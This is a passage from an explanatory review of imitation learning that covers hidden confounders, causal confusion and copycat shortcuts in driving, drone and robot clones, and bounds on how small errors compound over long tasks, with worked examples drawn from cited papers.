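Suppose the expert picks the right key 99% of the time, and the door sticks on 5% of pushes even with the right key. The clone picks key A, pushes, and the door stays shut. If the clone treats its choice as the expert's, the odds that A is the right key are 0.99 × 0.05 to 0.01 × 1. That is about 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%, so pushing again makes sense. If it treats its choice as an intervention, the odds are 0.05 to 1, or a probability of about 5%. The 83% figure would be correct for someone who had watched the expert pick A.

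Ortega and colleagues simulated a longer version with five slot machines. The best machine paid out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. The expert played the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Someone watching the expert should multiply the odds that the chosen machine is the best, compared with any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6 after each play, and then by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 if the play loses. A clone that applies this rule to its own plays therefore doubles the odds that a machine is the best when it plays that machine and loses.

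In two of the three runs they show, such a clone mostly played a wrong machine. In one, it chose the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. When the clone treated actions as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of each of three runs.

Demonstrations alone generally can't train a clone to follow the second rule. Once the clone picks a different key from the expert, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to a recording that starts with the clone's key doesn't help, because the expert may have faced a different lock there. Ortega and colleagues conclude that either an expert must respond to the clone's attempts during training, or someone must supply assumptions about the hidden variable. They add that the problem is negligible if the observations largely reveal the hidden variable, for example because the keys are clearly labelled.

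### The driver who hears a horn

Some hidden variables do no harm, and a causal diagram can show which. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021) imagine a self-driving car that learns from recordings of a human driver, who can hear other cars' horns although the recordings have no sound. In their simplified version, the positions in front, behind and to the side each have a 50% chance of containing another car. The horn sounds if the number of other cars is odd. The driver acts when he hears it, say by braking, and this is always the right decision.

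Suppose a driver brakes whenever the number of cars in three positions is odd. A clone with cameras covering all three positions can learn this rule and match the driver exactly. Without a side camera, the other two views give no information about whether the number is odd, so any policy that relies on them is right only half the time.

Zhang and colleagues devised the test that separates the two cases. It starts with a diagram of all the relevant variables, including the expert's action and the outcome, with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. It then erases the arrows that leave the action. Any remaining path between the action and the outcome exists because the expert responded to something that also affects the outcome. The test checks whether some set Z of variables that the clone observes blocks every such path, which formally means that the action and the outcome are independent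 given Z in the altered diagram.

In the horn example, one path runs from the braking back to the horn, then back to the car at the side, and from that car to the outcome. This path is open unless a side camera blocks it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that imitation is guaranteed to work if and only if such a set exists. The clone then only needs to copy how often the expert takes each action given Z. Without one, imitation fails in at least one situation that fits the diagram, though not necessarily in the real one. They also give a method that sometimes succeeds in these cases by using the probabilities in the recordings as well as the diagram.

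Kumor and colleagues extend the test to a series of actions. The extended test starts with the last action and works backwards, assuming at each step that the clone chooses all later actions. An early action can fail the test without harming the result if later actions make its effect irrelevant.

The test's weakness is that people have to draw the diagram and cannot confirm from recordings that it is complete. For example, few technicians could list everything they feel while plugging in a cable.

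### Finding the right key by trying

The two-key example fails the test for a single choice, because which key is right affects both the expert's choice and the outcome, and the clone observes nothing that blocks this path. But a clone that gets more than one try could still open the door.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study when a policy with memory can recover in this way. They require the hidden variable to stay the same throughout the attempt, the history to reveal it eventually, and early mistakes to be recoverable. A lock that jams permanently after one wrong key would violate the last condition.

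They prove that, under these conditions, a policy with memory can match the expert's average performance over a long attempt if it acts during training and learns from the situations it reaches. This requires a simulator, practice in the real environment or an expert who labels those situations. The average loss per step is at most εR, where ε is the error that remains after a long history and R is the most loss the expert can incur in recovering from one mistake. Errors from the first few steps don't affect this long-run average. The corresponding limit for behavioural cloning sums the errors from every step, so early mistakes can count permanently. They also prove that in some problems the clone does as badly as this limit allows.

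Swamy and colleagues tested this on a variant of the slot machine problem in which, after each play, the learner receives a signal that is sometimes wrong. With some settings, behavioural cloning with a full memory matched the expert. With others, which could be only slightly different, the clone picked one of five machines at random and kept playing it, so it was still right only one time in five after 2,000 plays.

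The change is so abrupt because whether the clone stays or moves on depends on which of two effects on the odds is larger. If the expert picks the right machine 90% of the time, each play of a wrong machine multiplies the odds that it is the right one by 36. Signals that are wrong 2% of the time divide those odds by about 42 on average, so the clone eventually moves on, but signals that are wrong 3% of the time divide them by only about 26, so it stays.

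They also trained simulated running robots to imitate an expert that knew a target speed. In one task, the learner could tell only whether it was running too fast or too slow. Clones given the last five steps of history did worse than clones given only the current step. When the expert instead labelled the situations the learner reached, adding history did not cause such a sharp decline.

### Retraining on the clone's own results

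*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trader who knows from private information whether a stock will rise or fall. Every recorded trade makes a profit, but the recordings leave out the trader's information. A model trained on them therefore predicts a profit after any trade, including one it picked at random, much as a language model may treat an answer it made up as correct.

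More recordings of the trader would not correct this prediction. Retraining the model on its own trades would correct it, because half of those trades lose money, but the model still wouldn't be able to tell which way the stock will move.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a related fault, predictor-policy incoherence, in which the hidden variable is how the player will act later. It can affect models that learn from players of mixed ability and then imitate only the winners. In their example, a player picks a heart or a diamond in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses.

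Among players who choose at random, twice as many winners start with a heart as with a diamond, because most players who start with a diamond fail to pick two more. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, and it wins two-thirds of its games. It would win every game if it always started with a diamond, because it would then always pick two more.

Each time the model retrains on its own winning games, the odds of starting with a diamond double, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1 and so on. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind converges on the best policy. Unlike behavioural cloning, it requires someone to record which games the model won, and the model has to be able to lose safely while it learns.

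### Using older history to remove noise

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, propose a method that uses only recordings. They consider two hidden influences at once. One is the expert's private knowledge, u. The other is noise, e, which the expert doesn't observe either, but which affects both the recorded situations and the recorded actions. In their example, an airline's staff set a profit margin using their knowledge of the season and coming events, and fluctuating operating costs then shift the final price. If s is the situation, the recorded action at step t is

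aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜ) + eₜ

Ordinary cloning with memory also learns to reproduce the noise. The recent history contains traces of it, so using them lowers the training error.

The remedy borrows a technique called instrumental variables from econometrics. An instrument is a quantity that is related to an input but not to the noise. Here the instrument is the history up to k steps ago, hₜ₋ₖ, where k is large enough for the current noise to be unrelated to anything that far back. The method looks for a policy π whose errors average zero given this older history:

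E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

First, a model learns to generate recent histories and actions from the older history. The clone then learns to predict the generated actions from the generated histories. Shao and colleagues argue that this breaks the misleading link that noise creates between recent histories and actions.

The method assumes that the noise is added to the action and averages zero, that its influence lasts no longer than a known limit, and that history older than this limit still helps predict the present. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that recordings generally can't confirm the limit, and that noise often isn't additive in fields such as healthcare.

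They tested the method on simulated ticket pricing and three simulated robots, using 40 recordings of 500 steps each. It did better than ordinary cloning with or without memory, which scored close to random in ticket pricing. Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. When the noise lasted 20 steps, the method did about as well in ticket pricing as an earlier one that ignores the expert's private knowledge.

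Even without noise, the method can't supply private knowledge that the history doesn't reveal. Shao and colleagues' upper bound on the execution error over T steps includes the term 2δT², where δ measures how much of that knowledge the history leaves out. Better training doesn't reduce this term. The policy also still treats its own past actions as if the expert had chosen them, so it could push the locked door.

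## Why can a clone that sees more behave worse?

A clone can fail even if the recordings contain everything the expert responded to. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two clones that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

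The brake light predicts braking because braking turns it on. A driver usually keeps her foot on the brake for many frames, and the light is on in nearly all of them. But when the clone drives, its own braking controls the light. When a pedestrian steps out, the light is off, so the clone doesn't brake and the light stays off.

The clone relies on a cue that accompanies the expert's action in the data but does not cause it, a mistake researchers call causal confusion. An intervention, such as switching the light on by hand, would expose the mistake because the clone would brake while the driver would carry on as before. Testing on held-out recordings would miss it, because the light and the braking occur together there too.

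De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari video games. Some clones also received the previous action, either as extra numbers or as a symbol printed on the screen. All the clones predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the clones without the previous action approached the expert's score. The clones that received it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, adding the previous action lowered both the clone's error on held-out recordings and its score in the game.

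An earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, set in a realistic video game, showed the same pattern. A clone that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and had about twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied widely.

### Right on 98% of steps

Suppose a driver chooses between "go" and "stay" at every step, and changes her choice once every 50 steps. A clone that always repeats her previous action is right on 98% of steps, and wrong only when she changes her choice. When the clone drives and the car is stationary, the previous action was "stay", so it stays forever, whatever the traffic light shows.

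Another clone might ignore the previous action and go by the traffic light alone, but misread the light in 5% of frames. It would be right on only 95% of steps, so it would look worse on any set of recordings. On the road it would drive jerkily, but it would set off within a step or two of the light turning green.

The best rule is to repeat the previous action unless the light has changed, but training favours this rule only weakly over plain repetition. In 10,000 recorded steps, the action changes only about 200 times, and perhaps 100 of those changes are starts. The network has to learn to find a small coloured light in an image from those 100 examples, while the other 9,900 steps do little to train it to do so.

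A clone that repeats its own mistakes in this way makes an error related to self-delusion, since it treats its last action as evidence of what the expert would do next. It can infer that action without receiving it directly, because two successive images show how fast the car is moving, and the speed reveals much of what the driver was doing with the pedals.

### Cars that would not set off

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found this fault in a realistic driving simulator. Their expert was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. The clones received a camera image, their own speed and a navigation command such as "take the next right". In the recordings, a stationary car almost always stays still in the next frame, so the clones learned to associate low speed with not accelerating.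 They stopped too often and struggled to restart, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

This resembles the robot arm that froze after training on idle frames, but here the image often shows the reason to move, such as a green light.

Codevilla and colleagues trained clones on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. They attributed a failure to inertia if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. They attribute this to a lack of variety, since the extra hours mostly repeated common situations.

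A partial remedy was to train the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well as to choose actions. This encourages the network to notice visual cues related to speed, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. It barely changed in regular traffic, and some cars still failed to restart.

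The random seed used in training also affected how clones tended to fail. Of two clones that differed only in their seed, one had more collisions, while the other often stopped for no good reason and stayed still until time ran out.

### Searching for the true causes

If a clone could tell which inputs the expert responded to, it could ignore the rest. De Haan and colleagues propose a way to find them. Suppose each observation X consists of n features, such as the position of a pedestrian and the state of the brake light. Each feature may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. Write G for a list of n ones and zeros that marks one such set. A single network f then learns a policy for every set:

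π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

The symbol ⊙ means that each feature is multiplied by its one or zero, which hides the features outside the set. G changes at random during training, so the network has to predict the expert's action from many combinations of features.

You can't identify the right G from low training error, because a policy that uses the brake light also predicts the expert's actions well. Choosing G therefore requires new information. You can ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most, or run some of the policies and record the total reward each one earns.

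Thirty features can form more than a billion sets, too many to try. The researchers assume that including a feature raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, whichever other features are included, and estimate those amounts by linear regression. In the two control tasks, tens of runs were enough to find the right features and recover most of the lost performance. Another method, which learns by comparing its own runs with the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 runs in one of these tasks.

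For the Atari games, another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. In two of the three games, choosing among these numbers by reward produced clones that did as well as those given the same compression but not the previous action. Choosing by asking the expert did not work in the games, probably because clones that agree more with the expert don't always score higher.

The method works best if each feature describes one thing. When the researchers mixed the features in one control task, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that separate features are not necessary in theory. They added the search to ACT and trained a simulated two-armed robot to pass a cube between its arms on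 a table with six other cubes. Removing those six cubes sharply reduced ordinary ACT's performance, while the version with the search did substantially better.

Another approach is to vary the starting state of the demonstrations, which the person recording them can usually choose. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses this variation to work out which inputs to hide from the clone, without expert queries, rewards or a causal diagram. In two simple simulated tasks, the method's performance approached that of a clone whose misleading inputs the researchers had removed by hand.

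### Making the last action hard to recover

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) targets the previous action specifically. A history of observations helped ordinary clones in five of six simulated tasks, but they still performed much worse than the expert.

Their remedy is adversarial training, in which one network learns to predict the previous action from the clone's internal features while the clone learns features that make this difficult. The previous action is usually also the right next action, so removing all information about it would also remove information the clone needs to predict the next one. They therefore condition the opposing network on the next action, which penalises the clone only for information about the previous action that the next one doesn't already provide.

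Wen and colleagues report that the resulting policies relied less on the previous action, and that the method overcame copying in a simulated two-legged walker. The new features predicted the expert's next action less accurately than those of an ordinary clone. A designer who compared the two by their error on recordings would therefore have chosen the ordinary clone, even though it relied more on copying.

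### Is the problem really causal?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) disputes this diagnosis. In the brake-light example, the clone sees both the pedestrian and the light, so nothing that influences the driver is hidden. With unlimited and sufficiently varied recordings, a flexible enough clone would learn the driver's true rule. The recordings already contain frames that contradict the shortcut, such as the first frame of each stop, when the driver brakes while the light is still off.

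They argue that clones learn the shortcut because the clones have too little data or are too limited to represent the expert's rule. Some error is then unavoidable, and a clone that relies on its own past actions concentrates this error where it does the most harm. One mistaken "brake" becomes an input that makes another "brake" more likely, which takes the car further from the situations in the recordings. They call this feedback-driven covariate shift, a form of distribution shift.

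How much harm this does depends on whether any policy the clone could learn matches the expert's, and on whether the expert at least occasionally visits the situations the clone reaches. C measures the second condition. It is the largest factor by which the clone visits any situation more often than the expert does. If an expert driver spends one frame in 10,000 standing at a green light and the clone spends half its time there, C is at least 5,000. If the clone reaches a situation the expert never visits, C is infinite.

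In a task of T steps, ε is the chance of a wrong action in situations the expert visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over afterwards. The penalty at each step is at most 1.

| Regime | Can the clone represent the expert's policy? | Is C finite? | Execution error of cloning | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Yes | Approaches zero with enough data | More demonstrations and a flexible network |
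| Goldilocks | No | Yes | At most TCuε, or T²ε if that is smaller | A simulator and the existing demonstrations |
| Hard | No | No | Can grow as T²ε | An expert who labels the situations the clone reaches |

For example, with 100 steps, a 0.1% chance of a wrong action, C = 5 and u = 1, the clone's total cost over the task can exceed the expert's by at most 0.5 in the Goldilocks regime and at most 10 in the hard regime.

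For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose running the clone in a simulator to see which situations it visits, then reweighting the recorded pairs to match. A situation the clone visits five times as often as the expert counts five times as much in training. The retrained clone visits somewhat different situations, so the process repeats. If the weights are accurate, the limit falls from TCuε to Tuε, or 0.1 in the example. This can't work in the hard regime, because some situations the clone reaches have no recordings to reweight.

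More demonstrations therefore help if they reduce ε or C. Another hundred hours of ordinary driving may do neither, which would fit Codevilla and colleagues' results. Recordings of unusual situations are more useful. The turbulence that forced Arentz's pilots to correct their course probably helped by reducing C. But if the clone cannot match the expert and keeps reaching places the expert would never go, someone has to show it what to do there. Even an expert's labels help little if the first mistake is irreversible.

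Spencer and colleagues also found that ordinary cloning did well on many standard test tasks. With 25 demonstrations, clones balanced a pole as well as the expert and scored 3,258 to the expert's 3,554 at controlling a simulated hopping robot. Spencer and colleagues say repeating de Haan and colleagues' experiments with better optimisation and different networks also gave reasonable results.

These results weaken the claim that cloning needs special causal methods, at least in simple tasks. The shortcut is still a risk in real robots, because their designers rarely know whether they have enough data or a suitable network. The two groups agree on much of the mechanism. De Haan and colleagues' clones often improved with more demonstrations, as expected from Spencer and colleagues' argument, and both groups accept that more demonstrations can't solve the problem a hidden cause would create.

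### Looking where the expert looked

Eye tracking gives a clue to what the expert responded to, and it takes less effort than asking about every decision. In *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), people played Atari games for 1,160 minutes and drove in a simulator for 71 minutes while a device recorded where they looked.

For each image, the method builds a gaze mask g, a map that is bright where the person was looking and dark elsewhere. The mask includes fainter, wider spots for moments shortly before and after, since people remember what they have just seen and often look at things before they become important. The training loss has two parts:

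L = L_BC + λ L_GP

L_BC is the ordinary cloning loss. L_GP is the average squared difference between the gaze mask and a map of where the network's image features are most active, and λ sets the weight of L_GP. The policy needs no eye tracker after training.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that their method's improvement over ordinary cloning was 179% larger than the next best method's in the Atari games and 76% larger in the driving simulator. If the next best method had gained 10 points in each, theirs would have gained about 28 and 18. These figures compare improvements, so they don't measure how well the policies performed overall.

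The method's theory assumes that misleading cues don't attract the expert's gaze. The researchers acknowledge that people do get distracted, and a driver might glance at the dashboard for reasons unrelated to braking. Gaze also identifies only a place in the image, so it can't discourage a clone from copying its last command or its measured speed if those are given to it as separate numbers.

### A shortcut that moved

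*AERO-VPA* (Lee, 2026) describes a clone trained to fly a simulated drone by imitating a planner that had a complete map. The clone learned from about 5.5 million frames of the planner's flights through computer-generated forests. Its typical error on held-out frames was only 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 missions when it flew the drone itself.

To find out which inputs the clone relied on, Lee took a frame from the expert's flights, replaced one input with that input's value from another frame, and measured how much the clone's command changed. Replacing the previous command typically changed the output by 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01. The clone was mostly repeating its previous command, which in the expert's flights was nearly always close to the next one.

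Lee then hid the last command and retrained the clone. It copied the drone's measured velocity instead and again failed every mission.

| Inputs hidden | Change after swapping last command | Change after swapping velocity | Change after swapping image | Error on expert frames | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 of 60 |
| Last command | – | 1.17 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 of 60 |
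| Last command and velocity | – | – | 0.43 | 0.31 | 24 of 180 |

The changes and errors in the table are medians in metres per second. The policy in the last row also trained on situations that earlier policies had reached and the planner had then labelled, so hiding inputs doesn't account for its successes.

When a drone flies smoothly, its last command, current velocity and next command are nearly the same, so a policy that can't see one of the first two can still copy the other. Hiding both forced the policy to use the image and the goal, but its error on expert frames rose to 0.31 metres per second. Even then, some information about the last command reached the policy through another part of the network. Hiding velocity also removes information the drone needs to tell when to brake.

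Training on the planner's labels gave the first successes, 38 of 180 missions with all inputs available. Further rounds did no better, and neither did hiding inputs at random or giving more weight to frames where the command changed. The first-round policy still copied its last command on expert frames, but it made more use of the image in situations it had reached itself.

Copying may not fully explain the crashes. The planner had every tree's position, while the drone's camera covered only 73 degrees, so some of the planner's turns had causes that didn't appear in the camera images. Lee also trained each version only once, and all the flights were simulated. The swap tests are stronger evidence than the mission counts because they show the clone ignoring its camera on the expert's own frames, before it could drift.

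### More inputs that can be unfamiliar

A longer history may do harm even if the clone isn't copying anything. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main problem is coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled demonstrators produce only a small fraction of them.

Suppose that 5% of the frames a clone encounters in rollouts look unlike anything in the recordings. A memoryless clone then receives an unfamiliar input on 5% of steps. If unfamiliar frames occur independently, a clone that uses the last 20 frames has at least one in its input on about 64% of steps (1 − 0.95²⁰). In practice unfamiliar frames tend to come in runs, so the share would be lower, but each one still stays in the longer input for 20 steps.

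Sobol Mark and colleagues tested clones on a simulated task in which a robot enters a seven-digit password on buttons that change places between attempts. The clone has to keep track of how many buttons it has pressed, so they trained the network to predict this number in addition to the expert's actions. This improved its predictions on new expert recordings, but in rollouts it lowered their accuracy from 86% to 18% and the success rate from 56% to 19%. The clone may have learned to infer the count from something like the rhythm of the expert's movements, which no longer works after a missed button.

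On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, clones that used only the current observation averaged a 14.4% success rate, and clones that used a full history averaged 12.8%. One clone with a history sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows into a bowl when its gripper was empty.

The paper's own method, BPP, replaces the full history with a few key moments, such as the opening of a drawer. A separate vision-language model identifies these moments. A robot that needs three tries to open the drawer then gets almost the same input as one that opens it on the first try. This raised the average success rate to 53.6%. The method still depends on the vision-language model identifying the moments correctly. If it labels an empty-handed drop as a successful one, the robot could finish early.

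Either explanation could account for these gains. During training, the key moments were always at least three seconds old, so BPP also removed most of the traces of the robot's latest action, which would have helped a clone that tended to repeat that action. There is better evidence for the coverage explanation from a task of swapping mugs in a coffee machine, where extra demonstrations at first made the clone with a full history worse, but with enough of them it caught up with BPP. The drone is harder to explain by coverage, because adding its last command as an input was enough to make it ignore the camera on frames from the expert's own flights.

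## How do small errors grow over a long task?

Even a clone that relies on the right cues makes occasional mistakes, and these can compound over a long task. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived an upper bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the task's length.

### One mistake, many lost steps

Consider a task of T steps with a short list of possible actions, where each step costs between 0 and 1. As before, ε is the clone's error rate in situations the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell's bound is

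J(clone) − J(expert) ≤ T²ε

One way to derive it is to follow the clone up to its first mistake:

1. Before that mistake, the clone has acted exactly as the expert would have. It is therefore still in situations the expert visits, where ε describes its error rate.
2. Let εₜ be the error rate at step t. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ.
3. After the mistake, the clone could be anywhere, so assume the worst: every step from t onwards costs 1, while the expert would have paid nothing. The mistake then costs T − t + 1, which is never more than T.
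4. Adding up over all steps gives a loss of at most T × Σₜ εₜ. The error rates average ε, so their sum is Tε and the total is T²ε.

The clone has T chances to make its first mistake, and each one can spoil up to T steps.

Suppose that ε is 0.001 and T is 100. The chance of a run without any mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%. Step t is lost if a mistake has happened by then, so the expected number of lost steps is

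Σₜ (1 − 0.999ᵗ) ≈ 4.9

The same clone would average only 0.1 mistakes on 100 separate situations from the recordings. Doubling the task's length raises the expected loss to 18.8 steps, almost four times as many.

The bound allows a loss of 10 steps here because it counts each mistake as a loss of all 100 steps. A clone can reach this limit if all its mistakes come at the start. For example, a clone with a 10% chance of a wrong first action and no mistakes afterwards also averages 0.001 mistakes per step, but it loses all 100 steps in a tenth of its runs, which is an average loss of 10 steps.

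*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites a similar result by Kääriäinen for programs that predict sequences. His formula applies to a program that writes alternating 0s and 1s by looking at the previous digit, and repeats that digit by mistake 0.1% of the time. After one repeat, every digit is wrong until the program repeats a digit again. Over 100 digits, the program gets an average of 0.1 digits wrong if it is given the correct previous digit each time, and 4.7 if it works from its own output.

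### When the clone can recover

The number of lost steps grows quadratically only if a clone keeps losing steps after a mistake. The table shows the expected number of lost steps when a clone that has gone off course has a fixed chance of recovering at each step, again with an error rate of 0.001.

| Steps in the task | Chance of no mistake | Lost steps if it never recovers | Lost steps with a 1% chance of recovery per step | Lost steps with a 20% chance of recovery per step |
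|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 4.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 81.9% | 18.8 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 368 | 83 | 5.0 |

If a cloned policy has a 20% chance at each step of recovering from an error, it takes five steps on average to recover. Its loss is then about 5εT, where ε is the chance of an error at each step and T is the number of steps in the task, so doubling the task's length doubles the loss. If the chance of recovery is only 1%, the loss at first grows faster than the task's length, then grows at a steady rate once the task is much longer than the average recovery time of 100 steps.

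Ross and colleagues prove a general version of this. As before, u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over. Let ε′ be the clone's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. Then

J(clone) − J(expert) ≤ uTε′

The proof compares runs in which the clone hands control to the expert at different points. Suppose the clone takes the first 30 actions in one run and the first 29 in another, and the expert finishes both. The runs can differ only if the clone's 30th action is wrong, and that error adds at most u. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end takes T such steps, each adding at most uε′ on average.

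If u is as large as T, as it is when one wrong step sends a robot over a cliff, this bound is no better than the quadratic one. But a small u doesn't guarantee that a clone will do well, because behavioural cloning reduces ε, not ε′. A driver who drifts onto the verge can steer back within seconds, so u is small, but a clone that has never seen the verge may be wrong at every step it spends there. The loss stays proportional to T only if mistakes can be corrected quickly and the clone has learned to correct them. Pomerleau trained ALVINN to do this with shifted images, and the DAgger method of Ross and colleagues has an expert label the situations the clone reaches.

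### A limit is not a forecast

For a given error rate, the quadratic bound covers the worst case, in which both the task and the arrangement of mistakes are as damaging as possible. In many tasks, errors do less harm. An error may make no difference, as when a driver changes lanes a second late on an empty road, or later actions may cancel its effect.

Training may also never produce the worst-case policy. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that in the example Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth, behavioural cloning matches the expert perfectly after a single demonstration. The example therefore shows how errors could grow for some policy with error rate ε, but not for one that cloning would learn on that task.

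Experiments also give a milder picture, as Spencer and colleagues found when ordinary clones came close to their experts on most standard test tasks.

### Counting whole runs instead of steps

The number of demonstrations a long task needs also depends on how quickly the error rate ε falls as demonstrations are added. The usual estimate is that ε falls in proportion to log|Π|/n, where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Substituting this into the quadratic bound gives a loss of order T² log|Π|/n for a task of T steps, so a task twice as long would seem to need four times as many demonstrations to keep the same loss.

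Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this combination can greatly overstate the problem. Instead of counting wrong steps, they consider ρ, the chance that the clone and the expert disagree at least once in a run. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, then

J(clone) − J(expert) ≤ Rρ

where R is the largest possible difference between the total costs of two runs. If the clone and the expert agree throughout, their costs are equal, and if they disagree anywhere, the costs differ by at most R.

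The value of ρ is the same whether the expert or the clone is in control, because if both start in the same place and meet the same chance events, they remain in identical situations until they first disagree. An estimate of ρ from the expert's recordings therefore applies to the clone's rollouts, with no correction for distribution shift.

The simplest case shows why training makes ρ small. Suppose that the expert's policy is one of the candidates, that none of the candidates act at random, and that training picks one that matches every recorded action. A candidate that disagrees with the expert in 10% of runs has only a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance of matching 100 demonstrations, or about 1 in 38,000. Allowing for all |Π| candidates, the chance is at least 1 − δ that every candidate that matches the recordings has

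ρ ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n

The bound on ρ doesn't depend on the length of the task. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, ρ is at most 1.7%. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the expected total loss is at most 1.7 over 100 steps and 17 over 1,000.

The older calculation takes the same 1.7% as a limit on ε and multiplies it by 100², giving a possible loss of 168 steps in a task of only 100. This figure is too high because it combines two worst cases that can't occur together. The error rate can be as high as 1.7% per step if the clone is wrong throughout 1.7% of runs and perfect in the rest, but those few bad runs add little to the average loss. For the loss to grow as T²ε, the mistakes have to be spread thinly over many runs, and a clone that made mistakes in that many runs would almost certainly have contradicted one of the demonstrations.

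### What log-loss measures

Most clones assign probabilities to actions instead of always picking one, so Foster and colleagues analyse the maximum likelihood objective, also called log-loss. For each demonstration, this objective sums log π(aₜ | oₜ) over the steps, which gives the logarithm of the probability that the clone would choose every one of the expert's actions.

Suppose a clone gives the expert's action a probability of 0.99 at each of 100 steps. If you score only its most likely action, it makes no mistakes. Its log-loss is only about 0.01 per step, but the total is 1.005, so the chance that it follows the expert all the way is e^(−1.005), or 37%. Because the total log-loss determines the probability of the whole run, minimising it also makes the complete recorded runs as probable as possible.

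Standard theorems about maximum likelihood then limit the difference between the expert's runs and the clone's. They measure it by the squared Hellinger distance,

D² = Σ (√P(run) − √Q(run))²

where P and Q are the probabilities of a run under the expert and the clone, and the sum covers all possible runs. If the expert always produces the same run and the clone reproduces it 90% of the time, D² is about 0.10. Foster and colleagues prove that ρ is at most 4D², and their final guarantee is

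J(clone) − J(expert) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

### The conditions for a horizon-free guarantee

This limit stays the same for longer tasks only if R and |Π| also stay the same. R is fixed when a task has a single score, such as whether a robot reached its goal. If a policy can lose 1 point at every step, R equals T, and the limit grows in proportion to the task's length.

Each candidate policy must also use the same rule at every step, as it does when one network chooses every action. If the clone learns a separate rule for each step, log|Π|, the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, is itself proportional to the number of steps T.

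If the expert's action varies in the same situation, the clone has to learn how often the expert takes each action. The error then generally falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations. The table shows how the limits scale when the complexity of each rule is held fixed.

| Expert | Clone's rule | One score per run | Cost at every step |
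|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts the same way | Same at every step | 1/n | T/n |
| Always acts the same way | Separate for each step | T/n | T²/n |
| Varies its actions | Same at every step | 1/√n | T/√n |

If the expert doesn't always act the same way in the same situation, and every step can carry a penalty, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as T², where T is the number of steps in the task. Foster and colleagues prove that no method avoids this in general, even one that can consult an expert during training. The number grows only in proportion to T if no single action can change the expected total penalty by more than a fixed amount.

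All these results assume that the candidate policies include the expert's. A clone without the expert's sense of touch, for instance, may be unable to represent the expert's behaviour. Foster and colleagues extend the guarantee to this case by adding a term for the distance between the expert and the best candidate, but they measure that distance over whole runs. A clone that is slightly wrong at every step is further from the expert over 1,000 steps than over 100, so the guarantee can still weaken as the task gets longer.

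*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) confirms that log-loss training can perform worse as the horizon grows when no candidate matches the expert. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) argues that how much worse depends on which distance one uses. The guarantee also fails if random errors corrupt the expert's feedback. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the horizon. The guarantee doesn't carry over to continuous actions either. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that the error can grow exponentially in that setting even when the expert is perfectly consistent.

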